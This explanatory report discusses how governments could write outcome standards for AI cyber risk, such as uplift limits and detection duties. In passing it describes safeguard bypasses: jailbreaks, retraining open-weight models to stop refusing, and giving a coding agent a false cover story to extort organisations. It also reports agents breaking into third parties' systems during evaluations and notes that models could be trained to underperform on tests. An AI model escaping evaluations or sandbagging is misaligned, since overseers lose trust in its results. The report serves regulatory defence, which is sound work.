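# Government outcome standards for AI cyber risk

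## What an outcome standard is and what it would regulate

An outcome standard sets a required result and lets the party that must achieve it choose the method. For example, a law may limit a factory's emissions and let the firm decide whether to fit a filter or burn a cleaner fuel. Two such standards would address the cyber risk of artificial intelligence. An uplift limit would cap how much more an AI system may help attackers than freely available tools already do. A detection duty would require an AI system that writes code to detect the vulnerabilities in that code.

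Governments took up the question in 2026, as AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, became competent at hacking. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, found that the AI of April 2026 had made offensive skills available to people with no special expertise. That summer, agents broke into third parties' systems during cyber evaluations, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*.

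### The terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something its owner did not intend to allow. For example, a login form has a vulnerability if it passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw.

An attacker who has an exploit still has a lot of work to do before causing damage. Defenders describe an attack as a chain of stages. The best-known version, the Cyber Kill Chain from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, has seven: the attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), pairs an exploit with a malicious program, delivers the package, triggers the exploit, installs a lasting foothold, opens a channel for remote control, and steals, encrypts or destroys something. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, covers the same stages in more detail. The stages matter for an uplift limit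 because an AI system can make one stage much faster without making the attack more likely to succeed, if the hard step is a different one. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, therefore tells companies to identify the steps that most obstruct attackers and focus on withholding help with those.

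A model is the trained program, a large file of numerical parameters that turns an input into an output. Users rarely interact with the model alone. A scaffold is the software around it that provides tools, memory and a working loop, so that the model can run a command, read the error message and try again. A model that looks harmless in a chat window can look capable inside a good scaffold. Safeguards are measures that refuse, block or monitor harmful use, such as classifiers that screen requests and checks on who gets access. They work only while the developer controls the machine running the model. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

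Uplift is the increase in what a person or group can achieve with an AI system, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is the tools, information and skills that an attacker presumably has without that system. Suppose a share $p_0$ of a group of novices breaks into a practice machine with the baseline alone, and a share $p_1$ does so with the AI system added. The uplift is $p_1 - p_0$. If 10 in 100 succeed without the system and 25 in 100 with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Human uplift studies make this kind of comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned one for RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), to find out how access to AI changes what people below expert level can do. A regulator has to know both quantities to calculate uplift, whereas a pollution inspector needs only one measurement.

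### Three kinds of rule

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by whether they apply when a firm plans, when it acts, or when it produces results.

A rule on methods regulates what a developer does. In cybersecurity, such a rule might require developers to scan all the code in a model's training data for known flaws. Compliance is easy to check, since the developer either ran the scan or did not. But the rule does not require the finished model to write safer code.

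A management rule regulates how a developer plans for risk. For example, a government might require each AI developer to publish a framework describing how it identifies and controls cyber risk, and to follow it. The US Department of Agriculture has regulated meat and poultry plants this way since 1996. Each plant must work out where contamination could enter, set its own limit for each critical point and keep records that inspectors can read.

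An outcome standard regulates a system's results. For example, it could ban any system that raises novices' success rate at a stated set of attacks by more than ten percentage points over the baseline. Most of the literature calls this a performance standard.

Nearly all AI regulation in the West consists of rules on management. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) finds only two exceptions, the EU's laws on digital services and digital markets. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk or a way to measure it. The international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, also leaves these details to the business. Hadfield and Clark contrast this approach with Canada's rule for soft toys, under which a toy fails if a sample of its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees,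 ignites within one second of contact with a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. An inspector can apply that rule with a ruler and a stopwatch. Nobody can yet apply a comparable test to how much a language model helps someone break into computer networks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical scheme for certifying AI systems, says that no major jurisdiction has publicly set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, whereas aviation long ago settled on one in a billion.

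In practice the three kinds overlap. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) reports on a workshop of US regulators and academics who preferred to think of a spectrum and noticed how much the wording of a standard matters. A railway can be required to keep trackside vegetation from becoming a fire hazard, or to keep it three feet from the rails. Both are outcome standards, but the looser wording lets the railway and the inspector disagree about what counts as a hazard, while the tighter wording prevents that dispute and may set the wrong distance. "Must not materially help attackers" is the loose version of an uplift limit. If a drafter tightens it enough to specify the exact test, scaffold and number of attempts, the result is close to a rule on methods. The workshop noticed the same tendency in nuclear safety, where a broad goal can come with a compulsory modelling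 procedure.

A government can also combine different kinds of standards. US rail rules require passenger cars to have a particular crash-absorbing design and also set how much of an impact the cars must absorb in a test.

### When a rule on results works, and when it fails

Outcome standards let firms choose how to reach a goal, which is useful because firms usually know better than the government how to do so cheaply. These standards also still apply when techniques change and a rule on methods would be out of date. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice of rule depends on how much it costs the government to measure results and how much the regulated firms differ from one another and change over time. When measurement is cheap, a rule on results is viable. When firms are similar and their technology is stable, the government can find a good method and require it. When measurement is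 expensive and firms differ, the remaining option is rules on how firms manage the risk.

AI developers train and guard their models in different ways and change their techniques within months, which is a strong argument against rules on methods. The case for an outcome standard therefore depends on whether regulators can measure the outcomes. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that they can't for general-purpose models. It compares such a model to a Swiss army knife, with too many uses, and so too many possible harms, to list in advance. A regulator who wanted to cap all the harms would have to monitor outputs that no outsider can follow, so the paper recommends rules on management instead. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) allows exceptions. It accepts that an AI-assisted car brake should pass the ordinary test for brakes, and that a rule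 might dictate how a chatbot responds to one well-specified danger, such as a request for instructions on self-harm.

The detection duty looks much like the brake. It concerns one function, and its output is code that an examiner can inspect, though slowly. The uplift limit is a harder case. It is narrower than "AI risk" in general, which answers the complaint about endless uses, but the complaint about monitoring still applies because the harm happens on somebody else's network, often unseen, and the attacker does not report which tools helped.

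A rule can be bad even if it is based on a measurable result. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes four ways this happens, and each likely has a counterpart in cybersecurity.

- Conflict. Outcome standards have a reputation for being reasonable and therefore peaceful, yet businesses and environmental groups have repeatedly sued the US Environmental Protection Agency over its emission limits. A number for permissible uplift would give developers and their critics something just as definite to fight over.
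- Fraud and gaming. Volkswagen evaded the US limit on nitrogen oxides for seven years. A developer that knew the test tasks could train a model to do badly on them.
- Teaching to the test. A firm can satisfy the letter of a rule honestly and still miss its purpose, for instance by blocking the phrasings that testers use and leaving the paraphrases open.
- Tunnel vision. The first US standard for child-resistant medicine bottles produced caps that adults could not manage either, so some adults left the bottles open, and the risk of poisoning rose. A code generator that flags every second line as dangerous would find almost every real flaw. Its users would soon stop reading the warnings.

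The last of these is the easiest to prevent, because regulators can set a second threshold. US regulators eventually required that adults be able to open child-resistant bottles. A detection duty similarly needs both a minimum recall (the share of real vulnerabilities that the system finds) and a maximum false-positive rate (the share of sound code that it wrongly flags).

A deeper difficulty is that the uplift limit would rest largely on prediction rather than measurement. A monitor in a smokestack can record what a factory emits, but no such record exists for rare disasters such as reactor accidents, so the regulator has to rely on a model of what would happen. Similarly, testers can count how many novices break into a practice machine, but they can only infer the risk to hospitals and power grids, which is what the public cares about. Coglianese and colleagues record one participant's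 worry that firms in this position slide into "legitimate self-delusion", interpreting their own data as favorably as possible without quite lying. Workshop participants also pointed out that even a precise threshold requires some knowledge of the dose-response relationship, such as how emissions translate into illness. Nobody knows that relationship for cyber uplift, so it is unclear whether ten percentage points more success in a trial would mean a few more nuisance attacks or a great many serious ones.

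Evidence on outcome standards in general is also limited. The workshop's organisers looked for systematic studies comparing them with other rules and found none. More than a decade later, Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, still judged the arguments for them "largely theoretical and conjectural". He concludes that a regulator should examine closely how it would enforce an outcome standard before choosing one, but he does not argue against using them.

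### Why cyber is harder than a chimney

Unlike pollutants such as nitrogen oxide, attackers adapt to the controls meant to stop them. They rephrase a refused request, split a task into innocent-looking pieces, or take half of the job to a different model. An uplift figure therefore applies only to the attackers the testers imagined and the tricks known on the day of the test. It can go out of date without any change in the system, as soon as someone publishes a better scaffold or a reliable way around the safeguards. Fire protection that was adequate for a building's original use may likewise be inadequate after a conversion, but that problem is milder because the new tenants are not usually trying to start a fire.

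The second complication is dual use, meaning that the same capability serves attack and defence. Finding a vulnerability is the first step towards either exploiting or repairing it. The ideal level of skill at finding software flaws is therefore well above zero, unlike the ideal level of a pollutant, which would be zero if cleanup were free. A developer could meet a crude uplift limit by refusing every question about security, but defenders would lose that help as well. Dual use also puts the two standards in conflict. A system that reliably finds the flaws in its own code will probably be good at finding them in other people's, so the detection duty requires a skill that the uplift limit restrains. A developer could try to satisfy both standards by controlling who uses the skill and on whose code, which works for a model behind a login but hardly at all for an open-weight one.

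Engineers have no special authority to decide how much help to attackers is tolerable for the sake of helping defenders, because that is a political question. Hadfield and Clark object for this reason to leaving such choices to private standards bodies. In their scheme and that of the non-profit Fathom, governments would set the outcome and approved private organisations would check whether it was met.

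The baseline, the share of novices who succeed without the regulated system, also changes over time. Sperisen and colleagues give an idea of how fast. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI assistance showed no statistically significant uplift and almost never solved the harder challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a commercial coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, which solved every one in under an hour with little guidance. Such exercises are easier than breaking into defended networks, and Claude Code was not a free tool. But if something comparable became free to download, the baseline in the example above might rise from 10 in 100 to 22. If the share who succeed with the regulated system stayed at 25, its uplift would fall from 15 points to 3. A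 system that exceeded a ten-point limit in spring could therefore be within it by autumn without any change to the system.

One argument for that result is that withholding a tool does little good once attackers can get an equivalent for free, and a rule that ignored this change would burden one developer without protecting anybody. The objection is that a relative limit doesn't cap the total capability available to attackers. Each new system is allowed to exceed the free tools by a set margin, the free tools catch up, and the next system can then exceed them by the same margin. Attackers can end up far more capable than they were, even if every developer complies at every step. An absolute limit on what a system can do, regardless of what else is available, would prevent this escalation for the systems it covers, but it would also forbid things that anyone can already download.

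## Writing a limit on uplift to cyberattacks

A drafter's first attempt at an uplift limit might read:

> The system shall not materially uplift offensive cyber operations.

A developer could not tell from that sentence whether its system complies. The sentence leaves out who gets the help, what they are trying to do, what baseline to use and how much help is too much. It also leaves out what to test, when to test, how sure the tester must be and what happens if the system fails.

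Wording of this kind is still common. Amazon's safety framework sets a threshold at "material uplift" to a moderately skilled actor, according to the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Other companies write "meaningful" or "significant". In a University of California, Berkeley white paper, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise these words for being undefined, which lets each company decide what they mean once it has a model to release. A drafter can improve on this wording by specifying what it leaves out, one item at a time.

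### The attacker

The same AI system can help one attacker a great deal and another hardly at all. A novice who cannot get a published exploit to run may only need an explanation of the error message. A state hacking team doesn't need that help, and benefits only if the system can do something the team cannot, or can do the team's work much faster.

Most company thresholds concern people with little skill. The Frontier Model Forum points out that they rarely cover well-resourced groups such as state teams, which may gain less from AI tools but could do the most damage with them. Amazon's threshold concerns an attacker between these two, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations.

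A limit on uplift needs to specify the attacker's time and money as well as skill, because a student with a year and a large budget is a different threat from one with a free weekend. In the threshold set by the AI coding company Magic, the malicious undergraduate has three months and $1 million of computing. The fullest description of an attacker is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. It describes a hostile group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million, their own attack infrastructure and no existing access to the target. The Code uses this description for protecting models from theft, but an uplift clause can specify the same details: the attackers' skill, number, time, money and starting access.

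A regulator can recruit a few hundred students for a trial. It cannot recruit a few hundred state hacking teams. A limit on help to moderately skilled people can therefore rest on what such people actually achieve, while a limit on help to states has to rest on expert judgement or on what the system does by itself. These are best written as separate clauses. For the moderately skilled attacker, the repaired version is:

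> The system shall not materially uplift offensive cyber operations **by moderately skilled attackers**.

A schedule attached to the rule would define the phrase, for example as a person with an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive security who works alone for up to T hours, with up to B dollars' worth of computing and no prior access to the target. The regulator would set T and B.

This wording measures help per person and ignores how many people get it. A rise of two percentage points in the success rate would mean 2,000 more successful attacks if 100,000 people each attempted one, but only one more if fifty people did. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether thresholds should guard against many novices or against one attacker whose attack has enormous effects. A regulator worried about many novices could set a stricter limit for widely used products.

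### The task

"Offensive cyber operations" covers everything from looking up a company's servers to sabotaging a power station. It also covers a lot of lawful work, since companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weak points. The clause therefore needs to list the tasks that count as attacks.

A 2026 post by Anthropic on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 offers a starting point. It explains how the company's classifiers sort requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

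- Prohibited use includes ransomware, sabotage of physical systems such as water supplies, hiding malware from antivirus software and removing stolen data. Defenders use some of these techniques too, but attackers gain far more from them.
- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, writing exploits, moving from one machine to another inside a network, and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would not easily find.
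- Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.
- Benign use includes writing secure code, installing patches, reading logs and taking malware apart to see how it works.

A drafter can list the prohibited activities and leave out the benign ones. It is usually clear from a request which kind of activity it involves. For example, a program that encrypts a hospital's files and displays a ransom note would not be used for maintenance.

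High-risk dual use is harder because the request looks the same whoever makes it. An employee testing a server and an attacker breaking into it both need to gain administrator access from an ordinary account. Anthropic writes that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation, neither of which a classifier can tell from the request. The company therefore expected to block the whole category until it had better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Asking users to explain themselves would not solve the problem. Jackson and colleagues recount that in early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills gave an AI coding agent a made-up cover story, then used it to extort 17 organisations in a month.

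The alternative is to check identities. OpenAI supplies GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, only to selected customers of a programme for authorised security work, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. An uplift clause can allow for both approaches by listing the high-risk tasks but counting them only when the attacker has no authority over the target. A trial's organisers know who has authority because they set up the scenario. They should let participants lie to the system about their authority, as real attackers do.

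The boundary between the two dual-use categories also depends on what other models can do. Finding a particular flaw could be high-risk in March but low-risk in September if several rival models can find it by then. A drafter doesn't need to account for this in the task list, because a clause that measures uplift against a baseline already adjusts for it.

A government must also decide whether to include fraud on the list. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover scams without malware, but Meta's cyber thresholds include automated large-scale scams. The government must then decide how well defended the target should be. Several companies refer to "hardened" targets or "best practice" security, but the Frontier Model Forum admits that there is little agreement on what these terms mean. The schedule should therefore specify which software the practice network runs, which patches it has and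 whether anyone is watching for intruders.

With tasks that an attacker either completes or does not, the clause can refer to a success rate:

> The system shall not materially **raise the success rate of** moderately skilled attackers **at any scheduled attack task**.

The word "any" matters because an average over twenty tasks could hide a large uplift on the one task that usually stops attackers. But adding tasks makes a harmless system more likely to exceed the limit on one by chance, so the list should be short.

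A limit on help to attackers also gives developers a reason to refuse requests from defenders. Anthropic already blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, and some benign ones, as a "safety margin" against letting dangerous ones through. A second clause could cap the share of benign requests that a system refuses.

### The comparison and the amount

The size of the uplift depends on whether attackers with the system are compared with attackers who have nothing, free tools, or last year's models. Amazon's threshold counts help beyond "other publicly available research or tools". Many other companies compare a new model with existing AI models, which Jackson and colleagues think could gradually make intolerable risks look normal.

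A limit on uplift should specify the date of its baseline as well as the tools, because without a date a developer and a regulator could use different baselines and both be right. Anthropic illustrates why the date matters with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a user had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks would treat this as serious. It would give the same jailbreak the lowest rating today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

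> The system shall not materially raise moderately skilled attackers' success rate at any scheduled attack task **above the rate that similar attackers reach with the baseline tools listed on the test date**.

Someone must still decide which tools are freely available enough to go on that list. "Similar" means both groups have the same range of skill, the same time and the same targets, so the system is the only difference between them.

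"Materially" can now give way to a number. Success rates can differ by a subtraction or by a ratio, and the choice affects which systems fail. If 1 in 100 attackers succeed with the baseline and 3 in 100 with the system, the rise is two percentage points, which sounds small, but it is also a tripling. If the rates are 40 and 60 in 100, the rise is twenty points but only a factor of 1.5. A ratio is the stricter measure for rare and difficult attacks, and a subtraction for common ones. Neither works well for experts who would succeed anyway and whom the system merely speeds up. For them a clause would have to limit savings in time or cost, as a few company thresholds do. For moderately skilled attackers, a subtraction is easy to explain and to compute:

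> The system shall not raise the success rate of moderately skilled attackers at any scheduled attack task **by more than X percentage points** above the rate similar attackers reach with the baseline tools listed on the date of the test.

### What to test

"The system" could mean the bare model, the product with its safeguards, or the product inside a scaffold someone else built. Jackson and colleagues found that company thresholds often leave this unclear. The choice depends on whether the law should target the model's capabilities, what the deployed product gives its users, or the harm that occurs.

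To apply a limit on capability, testers switch off the safeguards and give the model good tools. Such a limit covers dangers that safeguards cannot stop, such as a thief who copies the model or a jailbreak that nobody has found yet. It can also apply before any customer uses the model. However, it ignores who has access to the capability. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by NDTV, its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity, and to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A strict limit on capability would presumably forbid the model, although Mozilla has begun releasing fixes for the flaws the model found.

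A limit on the deployed product gives the developer credit for classifiers, monitoring and identity checks. Testers use the product as a customer would and try to get around the safeguards. This catches weak safeguards and any powerful scaffold that the developer ships with the model, but it doesn't cover theft of the model or anything that happens inside the company before release. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in the summer of 2026, so a rule about released products would not have applied to them.

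Regulators can apply a rule that responds to harm without predicting how attackers will behave. The rule covers routes to damage that no tester imagined, and it doesn't restrict a system that looks dangerous in testing but hurts nobody. However, it applies only after the damage is done, and investigators have to show that a particular AI system contributed, which is difficult when attackers hide their tools. It can also miss harm spread across many small incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), focuses on single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The extortionist who hit 17 organisations demanded up to $500,000 from a victim. If every victim had paid that much, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the law's $1 billion threshold.

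The main limit is best set on the deployed product, because this rewards developers for keeping dangerous skills away from attackers without making them give up the skills. It needs support from a capability test, which shows how much depends on the safeguards, and from reports of actual harm, which show whether the product test was realistic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve companies' safety policies, recommends linking capability to safeguards with an if-then rule. If a measured sign of risk passes a set level, a measured sign of control must reach a matching level. For example, a model that completes most of the attack tasks with its safeguards off might need safeguards that withstand a month of expert attempts to break them.

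Safeguards cannot limit the uplift from an open-weight model. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes system-level safeguards, such as filters that screen requests, from model-level ones, such as training the model to refuse. The filters stay on the developer's computers when someone downloads the model. The refusal training comes with the download because it is part of the parameters, but the new owner can train the model further until it stops refusing. The developer also cannot see the requests, check who is making them, or fix weaknesses discovered later.

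The EU's Code reflects part of this reasoning. It requires safeguards robust enough for the way a developer distributes its model, including against attempts to remove them by further training. It lists initially withholding the parameters as an example of a safeguard. The developer's duty to protect the model from theft ends when the parameters become public. A test of an open-weight product therefore has to measure the bare model's capability.

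Open-weight developers may object that this treats them more harshly than competitors with equally capable models. It does, because their users get more of the capability. They can still comply by building a model that lacks the dangerous skill, for instance by filtering the training data, but that model will probably be worse at defence as well.

The repaired clause covers hosted and open-weight systems with the same words:

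> When tested in its released form and with the scaffolds and safeguard bypasses that attackers could obtain, the system shall not raise the success rate of moderately skilled attackers at any scheduled attack task more than X percentage points above the rate that similar attackers reach with the baseline tools listed on the test date.

For a hosted product, a bypass might be a published jailbreak or a false identity that passes the vetting. For an open-weight model, it includes retraining. The wording also prevents a developer from passing by testing its model in a poor scaffold. The European Commission's chapter similarly requires evaluators to be at least as skilled as the relevant attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, and to use a scaffold and tools at least as good as those users are likely to give it. The developer's internal use of the model would need a separate clause.

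### When to test, and how sure to be

Models need testing after release as well as before, because a new scaffold or jailbreak can make earlier results obsolete. The EU's Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, and another if later developments undermine the developer's case for releasing it. The developer's report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which that case would no longer hold. An uplift clause should likewise require new tests after material changes and at regular intervals.

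> The system shall not raise the success rate of moderately skilled attackers at any scheduled attack task more than X percentage points above the rate that similar attackers reach with the baseline tools listed on the date of the test. It shall be tested against this limit **before release, after each material change and at least every M months**, in its released form and with the scaffolds and safeguard bypasses that the attackers could obtain.

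The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so only the test before release can prevent harm. The model should have to pass that test by a safety margin. The Code requires such a margin for all the models it covers, to allow for later improvements in capability, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that stop working.

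The clause still treats the rise in success as if testers could observe it exactly. In fact they estimate it from a sample. Take the earlier example, in which 10 of 100 people succeed with the baseline and 25 of another 100 succeed with the system. The estimated rise is $\hat{d} = 0.25 - 0.10 = 0.15$, and its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between repeated trials, is

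$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{100}} \approx 0.053.$$

The testers can be 95% confident that the true rise is below $\hat{d} + 1.645 \times SE$, or about 24 points. They can also be 95% confident that it is above $\hat{d} - 1.645 \times SE$, or about 6 points. Suppose the limit is ten points. At that level of confidence, the developer can't prove that the system is within the limit, and the regulator can't prove that it is over. The result therefore depends on who carries the burden of proof, so the clause must assign it.

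There is a good case for placing the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the system best and can pay for a larger trial. If the regulator carried the burden, a developer would benefit from small and sloppy trials, because they rarely prove anything. But the burden is heavy. If a system truly raises success from 10% to 15%, well within a ten-point limit, the developer would need about 540 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of passing.

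A regulator could spare the developers of weaker systems that expense. The EU's Code reduces some duties for a model that scores no higher on short benchmarks than one that has already passed a full assessment, provided there is no other reason to think it riskier. The Frontier Model Forum would object to relying on a single trial, since its members use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. That approach makes sense for a company deciding what to do next, but a legal limit needs a result that two examiners would both reach. A regulator might therefore use other evidence to decide who has to run the trial, and use the trial's result to decide whether they comply.

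> Before release, after each material change and at least every M months, the developer shall show with 95% confidence that the system does not raise the success rate of moderately skilled attackers at any scheduled attack task by more than X percentage points above the rate that similar attackers reach with the baseline tools listed on the date of the test. The developer shall test the system in its released form and with the scaffolds and safeguard bypasses that the attackers could obtain.

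### What happens when a system fails

The last gap is the consequence, which determines whether the clause is a limit. An outcome limit forbids a result, while a trigger requires a developer to act, such as by writing a report or adding safeguards, once a system reaches a certain level. The table below compares the main existing texts. In it, a zero-day exploit is one that uses a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker.

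| Text | Attacker | What counts | Baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The model, with no meaningful human oversight | A cyberattack that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Leaves out information already public in similar form | Developer plans for the risk, assesses it and reports on it |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | The same planning and reporting duties |
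| EU Code of Practice | "Malicious actors" of any skill | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including through much lower barriers to entry | None stated | Developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable |
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | "Existing bottlenecks" | Stronger safeguards |
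| OpenAI, Critical | Chiefly the model itself, with tools | Zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack planned and carried out from a general goal | None stated | Stronger safeguards and restricted access |
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person | Finding new, valuable vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Other public research and tools | Further safeguards |

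SB 53 requires large developers to write about catastrophic risks, as the law defines them, but does not ban creating one. Developers must publish a framework with thresholds they set themselves, summarise their assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The cyber part of the definition also leaves out most uplift. The definition counts "expert-level assistance" to a person for biological and other weapons of mass destruction, but for cyberattacks it counts only what the model does with no meaningful human oversight. A model that turned students into competent intruders would fall outside the cyber part, however much damage they did. Cases in between would end up in court. Jackson and colleagues describe an espionage campaign, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI did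 80 to 90% of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group. Lawyers could dispute whether the remaining 10 to 20% was meaningful oversight.

SB 53 could create a real limit in one way, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework said it would never release a system that provides more than a certain amount of uplift, that promise would become a legal duty. The company could later change the promise, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as violating a framework, partly because the frameworks are vague.

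New York adopted California's approach. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original definition of harm with California's "catastrophic risk", as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York's law therefore has the same gap for human attackers as California's.

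The EU's Code comes closest to an outcome limit. A developer that signs it must define measurable levels of capability for cyber offence and may release a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, or add safeguards and assess the risk again. But the Code lets the developer choose these levels. If the EU's AI Office accepted the justification, a developer could define its highest level as taking over a national power grid unaided, show that its model cannot do that, and release the model even if it greatly helps ordinary criminals.

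Reaching one of OpenAI's levels triggers stronger safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach Critical, the highest level, and described stronger monitoring and security in response. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs and that the company was rewriting the framework that contains the levels. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which had a Critical rating, to vetted customers. The rating affected who could use the model but did not stop its release. That may well be the right policy for a tool that finds flaws in Firefox, but it doesn't limit capability, and the framework sets no limit on uplift either.

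Amazon's threshold has the best wording for a drafter to borrow because it specifies an attacker, a task and a baseline. However, it doesn't specify how much uplift is too much, and it is also a trigger. Meta's thresholds are triggers as well, although the Frontier Model Forum calls them "outcome-based", meaning that they describe events, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected company network, instead of skills. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies they reviewed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to reserve the right to decide later whether to take steps as serious as pausing development.

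None of these texts, then, sets a public limit on how much an AI system may help a human attacker. To create one, the clause has to attach a prohibition to a failed test:

> Before release, after each material change and at least every M months, the developer shall show with 95% confidence that the system, tested in its released form and with the scaffolds and safeguard bypasses that the attackers could obtain, does not raise the success rate of moderately skilled attackers at any scheduled attack task by more than X percentage points above the rate that similar attackers reach with the baseline tools listed on the date of the test. **A developer that cannot show this shall not release the system in that form and, if it has already done so, shall withdraw or restrict it until it passes a new test.**

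The words "in that form" keep the prohibition from being broader than necessary. A model that fails the test as a public chatbot might pass as a service for verified security firms, if impostors cannot get access, and one that fails as a download might pass as a hosted product with classifiers. The clause specifies the test in considerable detail, but the developer can still choose whether to remove the model's cyberattack skills, put safeguards around them or restrict who can use them.

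## Deciding which tools count as freely available

The uplift clause compares attackers who have the system with similar attackers who have "the baseline tools listed on the test date". The choice of tools for that list can decide whether a system passes. Suppose moderately skilled attackers succeed at a task 10% of the time without AI, 35% with free tools and open-weight models, 50% with the best rival model on sale, and 60% with a new model.

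| What the comparison group has | Its success rate | Uplift from the new model | Under a ten-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 50 points | Fails |
| Free tools and open-weight models | 35% | 25 points | Fails |
| Those and the best rival model | 50% | 10 points | Just passes |

The new model is the same in every row. (These are true rates. A trial could only estimate them, so the developer in the last row would struggle to prove that it passes.)

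### The argument from marginal risk

Putting any tool on the list assumes that a regulator should care about marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea its best-known form. Opponents of publishing models' parameters had cited experiments in which an open-weight model gave dangerous help. Kapoor and colleagues replied that such an experiment shows little unless someone also checks what the same person could do with a search engine or a closed model. They proposed six steps: describe the threat, estimate the risk that exists without open models, list the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions. They applied these steps to published research on cyberattacks, bioweapons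 and other misuse, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

Models have improved so much since 2024 that this finding is no longer much use to a regulator. But the reasoning behind it still holds, because withholding a product does little good if attackers can do the same thing without it.

Testing each product against everything else available can miss the harm from two products released together. Suppose attackers succeed 35% of the time with free tools, and two companies each release a model that raises the rate to 60%. Neither model adds anything once the other is available, but together they add 25 percentage points over the free tools, a gain attackers would lose if both companies withheld their models. A regulator who tests one company at a time and includes the other's model in the baseline would excuse both. The result therefore depends on whether the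 baseline includes models whose release the rule could have prevented.

### Four possible lists

The strictest option is to count no AI tools as freely available. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework comes close to this for biological weapons, since it compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. This baseline is stable, and a developer gets no credit for what other companies have released. But the developer is also held responsible for help that attackers can already get for free. The baseline is also becoming awkward to test against, because search engines now show AI-written answers above the links. Trial organisers would have to switch those answers off, and they would then be studying attackers who work without AI, a group that is disappearing.

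A looser list adds search engines and public security tools, such as scanners, which check systems for known flaws, and fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it crashes. Amazon's threshold probably fits this list because its baseline is public research and tools, although a lawyer could argue that a downloadable model is also a tool. This list favours a developer whose model repeats textbook knowledge but withholds anything beyond it.

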